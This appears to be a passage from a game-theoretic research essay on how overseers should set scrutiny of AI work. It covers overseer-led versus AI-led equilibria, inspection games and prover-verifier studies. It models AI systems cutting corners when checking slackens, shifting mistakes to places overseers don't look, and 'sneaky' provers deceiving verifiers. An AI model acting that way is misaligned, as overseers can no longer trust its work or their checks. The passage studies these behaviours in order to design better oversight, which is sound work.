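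Cursor's models take longer to adapt than the interval between releases, though, because each release is only a small training step. Both Cursor teams release often so that each step can use data from the current version, since older data show how a different model behaved. Suppose each step closes 1% of the gap between the model's behaviour and its best response to current users. The model would need about 100 releases to close 63% of the gap, which would take eight days at Tab's pace and three weeks at Composer's. That is close to the two weeks assumed for checking habits to adapt, so neither the model nor the habits would be clearly faster.

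Tab's training also shows that a fast fixed-opponent learner responds to what users accept. In the team's simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for making no suggestion, so it does best to make a suggestion whenever it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But if users later began to accept suggestions with less thought, weaker ones would pass the 25% threshold, and within hours the model would be training on the laxer standard.

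Composer's loop may slow down as agents take on longer tasks. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect users to increasingly leave agents to work for several hours before responding. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

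## Whether overseers are better off leading

In the running example, the overseer gains by leading but gains more if the AI leads. The AI also does best when it leads, so both sides prefer the same order. In the regression example, both preferred people to lead. But the measure of how well the overseer does leaves out any harm that overseers can't see.

### Why following can be better

Corner-cutting is 1/3 whichever side leads, down from 1/2 at the Nash equilibrium. The amount of checking depends on which side leads.

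| Outcome | Uncaught shortcuts | Cost of checking | Overseer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Overseer leads | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| AI leads | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.278 |

An overseer who leads has to check two-thirds of the work, because only the checking keeps corner-cutting down. An AI that leads cuts fewer corners, because its training accounts for overseers relaxing when it does. The overseer then needs to check only a third of the work, and the saving outweighs the extra shortcuts that get through.

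If the follower always has a single best response, the leader does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extended this result to followers with several equally good responses. In that case, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as its Nash payoffs.

Followers have no such guarantee. They gain if the leader moves away from its Nash behaviour in a direction that suits them, and lose otherwise. The overseer gains when the AI leads, because the AI then cuts fewer corners, but the AI loses when the overseer leads, because the overseer then checks more, which raises the AI's training cost from −0.125 to −0.056. In the bar experiment, people did better at the machine's optimum than at the Nash equilibrium, but worse than when they led.

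Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, found the same pattern in law enforcement. In their model, catching an offender undoes some of the harm, as catching a shortcut does here. The enforcer does better as either leader or follower than at the Nash equilibrium. Leshem and Tabbach compare the offender-led outcome to a tacit agreement in which the police ease off as long as a crime organisation restrains itself. The enforcer does better following than leading if the sanction is low enough, because more enforcement then does little to deter offenders.

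In the running example, a caught shortcut earns the AI nothing but carries no penalty. Suppose training also penalises caught shortcuts, adding s·a·h to the AI's cost. The AI's best response becomes a = 1 − (1+s)h, as long as that is not negative. The overseer still prefers to follow if s is below 1/2, but prefers to lead if s is above 1/2. At s = 1, the penalty for a caught shortcut equals the gain from an uncaught one. An overseer who leads then checks half the work, the AI takes no shortcuts, and the overseer's cost is 0.125, compared with 0.18 if the AI leads and 0.278 at the Nash equilibrium.

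The overseer can't choose to follow, though, if developers train the AI only on its latest log. The choice is then between the Nash equilibrium and leading.

### Failures that overseers never see

Suppose the AI also makes rare mistakes that overseers never learn about, such as a security flaw that attackers exploit years later without anyone tracing the attack to it. Checking can prevent these mistakes even if nobody notices them. For example, a reviewer who asks for a simpler version of confusing code may remove a flaw without knowing it was there.

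Let this hidden harm be L(1−h), where L is the harm when nobody checks anything. Overseers don't react to what they never see, so scrutiny and corner-cutting stay the same at each equilibrium. Only the overseer's true cost changes:

| Outcome | Scrutiny (h) | True cost, L = 0 | True cost, L = 0.5 | True cost, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer leads | 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Nash | 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
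| AI leads | 1/3 | 0.278 | 0.611 | 0.944 |

AI leadership becomes worse for the overseer than overseer leadership when L exceeds 1/6, and worse than the Nash equilibrium when L exceeds about 0.58. Visible shortcuts do 1 unit of damage when the AI cuts every corner and nobody checks, so hidden failures need to do only a sixth as much damage to make overseer leadership better for the overseer than AI leadership.

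An organisation that doesn't know L can use its average estimate of L, because the costs rise linearly with L. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that L is 1, and otherwise expects no hidden harm (L = 0), the average is 0.2 and it should prefer to lead.

The ranking depends on whether the AI deserves the trust it earns. When the AI leads, overseers see it taking fewer shortcuts and check less of everything, which is reasonable if hidden failures also become rarer. With hidden harm of L(1−h), the AI's care over visible work has no effect on its hidden failures. If the hidden harm is instead M·a(1−h), it falls as the AI cuts fewer corners. The AI-led outcome is then better for the overseer than Nash for any M, and better than leading if M is below 1/2.

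Overseers can't distinguish these cases using only their own experience. Worse, a training process that rewards the AI when overseers relax could also reward it for moving its mistakes to places where overseers don't look. They would need other evidence about hidden harm, such as a thorough audit of a small sample or incident reports from other organisations.

An overseer with a good estimate of L could set scrutiny to h = (2+L)/3, the level that minimises the true cost after the AI responds. At L = 1 this means checking everything, and the true cost would be 0.5, compared with 0.667 for an overseer who leads without knowing about the hidden harm.

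### Games between provers and verifiers

Researchers have asked a similar question about AI systems that check other AI systems. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier. The prover argues that the answer to a question is "yes", whether or not it is, and the verifier tries to answer correctly. A checking method is sound if no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim, and complete if some prover can make it accept every true one.

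They compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn which problem they face:

| Order of play | Is every sound and complete method an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first, before seeing the problem (two versions) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the problem | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
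| Prover chooses first, and the verifier chooses before seeing the problem | No | No | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Verifier sees the problem before choosing (four versions) | No | No | The verifier adopts a fixed answer instead of a way of checking |

A leading prover fails because the verifier will learn to interpret whatever messages the prover commits to. Suppose half of all claims are true. If the messages differed between true and false claims, the verifier would learn to assign the false ones a near-zero probability of being true. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes", so a few near-zero probabilities make the average loss very large. If the messages carry no information, the verifier answers 50% every time and the loss is only 0.69. The prover therefore does best by telling the verifier nothing useful, a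 failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

A verifier that moves first can commit to accepting only claims that come with a proof it can check. The prover then does best by supplying real proofs of true claims, and it has none for false ones. When both choose at once, they can end up with the prover sending useless messages and the verifier ignoring them, since neither gains by changing alone.

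Unlike the overseer-led outcome in the running example, every verifier-led equilibrium here is also a Nash equilibrium, so two fixed-opponent learners can stay at it. In the first experiment, the verifier had to identify a hidden bit. The prover had 16 possible messages, including one it could send only if the bit was 1. The verifier was the faster side, with five updates for every prover update, but the pair still learned a sound method in which the verifier answered "1" only when it received that message.

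In the second experiment, the verifier had to judge the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could examine only part of the image. The prover suggested where to look.

Anil and colleagues then froze the verifiers and optimised new provers, or the messages themselves, to fool them. Verifiers from the prover-verifier game scored at least 0.99 at rejecting false claims, while those trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero. The results tables label this score "precision", but it must be the share of false claims rejected, which the text also reports, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.

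In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models solving grade-school maths problems. In each round they trained a small verifier on solutions from earlier provers. They then trained a larger prover to convince it, using correct solutions when in a "helpful" role and wrong ones when in a "sneaky" role.

Human contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A prover trained only for correct answers solved more problems, but the contractors struggled to evaluate its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call this trade-off a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to reduce the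 tax by training separate "translator" models to present a solver's work to the verifier.

The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. If the lower limit applies to people too, the method could stop working as AI systems become much more capable than their overseers.

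Kirchner and colleagues proved that a verifier-led equilibrium is equivalent to sound and complete checking when the prover can use any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. But in their experiment, the verifier did not lead in the sense used here. Each round trained it as a fixed-opponent learner, on existing solutions rather than on how the next prover would respond. The experiment therefore shows the value of practising against deceptive solutions, but not the value of leading.

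Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that Anil and colleagues' equivalence can fail without the restrictions Anil and colleagues placed on the players' strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day recovered the equivalence in a game with several rounds of messages by scoring both players on their worst cases instead of their average performance. To find the verifier-led equilibrium, they describe Fiez and colleagues' learning rule, with the verifier as the slow leader and the prover as the fast follower.

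However, the rule's total derivative takes too much computation to calculate for large models, and the experiments didn't use it. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini checked programs for subtle bugs while exchanging messages with the larger GPT-4o. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

Newer models can resist some deception without playing such a game first. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted wrong answers from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.1% of runs on difficult science questions. The rate was 9.1% when Sonnet was told that it was facing a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Neither model had been trained against the other, so a prover trained against this verifier might deceive it more often.

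The checking side doesn't have to lead in every protocol. The prover leads in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover that always answers correctly wins that game against any opponent, and the proof can construct the opponent's strategy only after the prover's strategy is fixed.

### Announcing an inspection rate

Game theorists have studied commitment to a level of checking since the 1960s, initially for arms control. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, assumed that an inspector can announce the probability of an inspection in advance. The inspected side cannot openly threaten to violate the agreement, because it has promised to comply. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, conclude that leadership is a natural role for inspectors.

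Suppose the other side gains 1 from a violation the inspector misses and loses 1 from one the inspector finds. The inspector loses 0.2 for each inspection, 1 for each missed violation, and 0.5 for each detected one. Without commitment, the inspector inspects half the time and the other side violates 40% of the time. Neither can gain by changing its own rate, and the inspector's average loss is 0.4.

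If the inspector instead commits to inspecting very slightly more than half the time, the other side no longer gains by violating, so it complies. The inspector's cost falls to about 0.1, although the amount of inspection is almost exactly the same as before. Without the commitment, some violations have to continue, because an inspector who expected none would stop inspecting.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows the same thing happening in a game played over many periods. An inspector with a limited number of inspections commits to the same random schedule it would use without commitment, and the other side complies as long as any inspections remain.

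Heavier penalties can't replace the commitment. If the penalty in the example rises from 1 to 3, an inspector who hasn't committed inspects only a quarter of the time, and the violation rate stays at 40%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI that solves problems and an auditor. The higher penalty does help an inspector who has committed, because deterring violations then takes half as many inspections.

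The inspector announces a rate rather than a list of dates, because the other side could comply on the listed dates and violate on the others. An overseer who commits to h = 2/3 likewise has to choose at random which work to check.

Avenhaus and colleagues argued that only inspectors can lead, because someone who plans to break the rules can't credibly announce it. Leshem and Tabbach replied that offenders don't need to announce anything if their conduct is visible and they can't take it back. A deployed AI can meet both conditions, because its training stays fixed until the next release and overseers can learn how it behaves, at least in the work they check.

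### Why a slow habit is not a commitment

A leader chooses a level for its eventual effect and keeps to it. A habit may change just as slowly, but nobody chose its level, and it drifts with recent experience. In the running example, the slow overseer's h passes through 2/3 on its way down to 1/2.

An organisation that looks ahead can behave like a committed leader without binding itself. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studied one long-lived inspector and a population of short-lived, imperfectly rational offenders. A forward-looking inspector did as well as one who could commit to an inspection rate. An overseer who faces a series of AI versions could do the same, but a slow overseer does not necessarily look ahead.

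A written rule can keep scrutiny steady even if individual reviewers don't look ahead. For example, an organisation could require reviews of a random two-thirds of the AI's changes and let only managers alter the figure. Reviewers then couldn't check less for a short-term saving. Formal inspection systems already work somewhat like this. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that inspectors notify the other side of their safeguards procedures. India's data protection rules require organisations classed as significant data fiduciaries to have an independent audit every year.

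An organisation that can't trust itself to keep a rule can delegate enforcement to a separately paid supervisor. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites economic research in which this restores the commitment, though the supervisor may collude with the side being inspected.

A rule that sets the number of reviews doesn't control how carefully people do them, though. In *Who Should Do What?*, a coordinator decides which tasks get human review, but the reviewers' effort still adapts to the AI's accuracy. Suppose a rule requires checks on two-thirds of the work, and reviewers catch only half of the shortcuts in what they check. Effective scrutiny is then 1/3, and the AI's best response is a = 2/3. If the reviews cost as much as before, the overseer's cost is 0.667, which is twice the cost the rule was meant to achieve and well above the Nash cost. A drop in attention that large is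 plausible, given how far testers' catch rate fell within a single session of approving commands.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the Indian audits. If an auditor examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and finds 80% of the deficiencies in them, the chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% per audit and 69% over three annual audits. The book argues that the detection rate matters more than the audit cycle. But by its own formula, perfect detection would raise the three-year figure to only 78%, while two audits a year would raise it to 90%. The better argument for improving detection is that automated checks can do it at almost no extra cost.

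An organisation could also base its rule on detection, by planting known faults in the review queue and requiring reviewers to find a certain share of them. This would measure attention directly, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

The right level is also harder to calculate when one rule covers several AI systems that respond differently. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that finding a leader's best commitment is computationally hard even with two followers.

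Rules can also become outdated, so they need occasional revision. Suppose developers make the training penalty on shortcuts ten times as steep, so that the AI's best response is a = (1−h)/10. A leader should now check only a sixth of the work, for a loss of 0.083. An organisation that still checks two-thirds has a loss of 0.233, while one that simply reacts to the current AI reaches a Nash equilibrium with a loss of 0.087.
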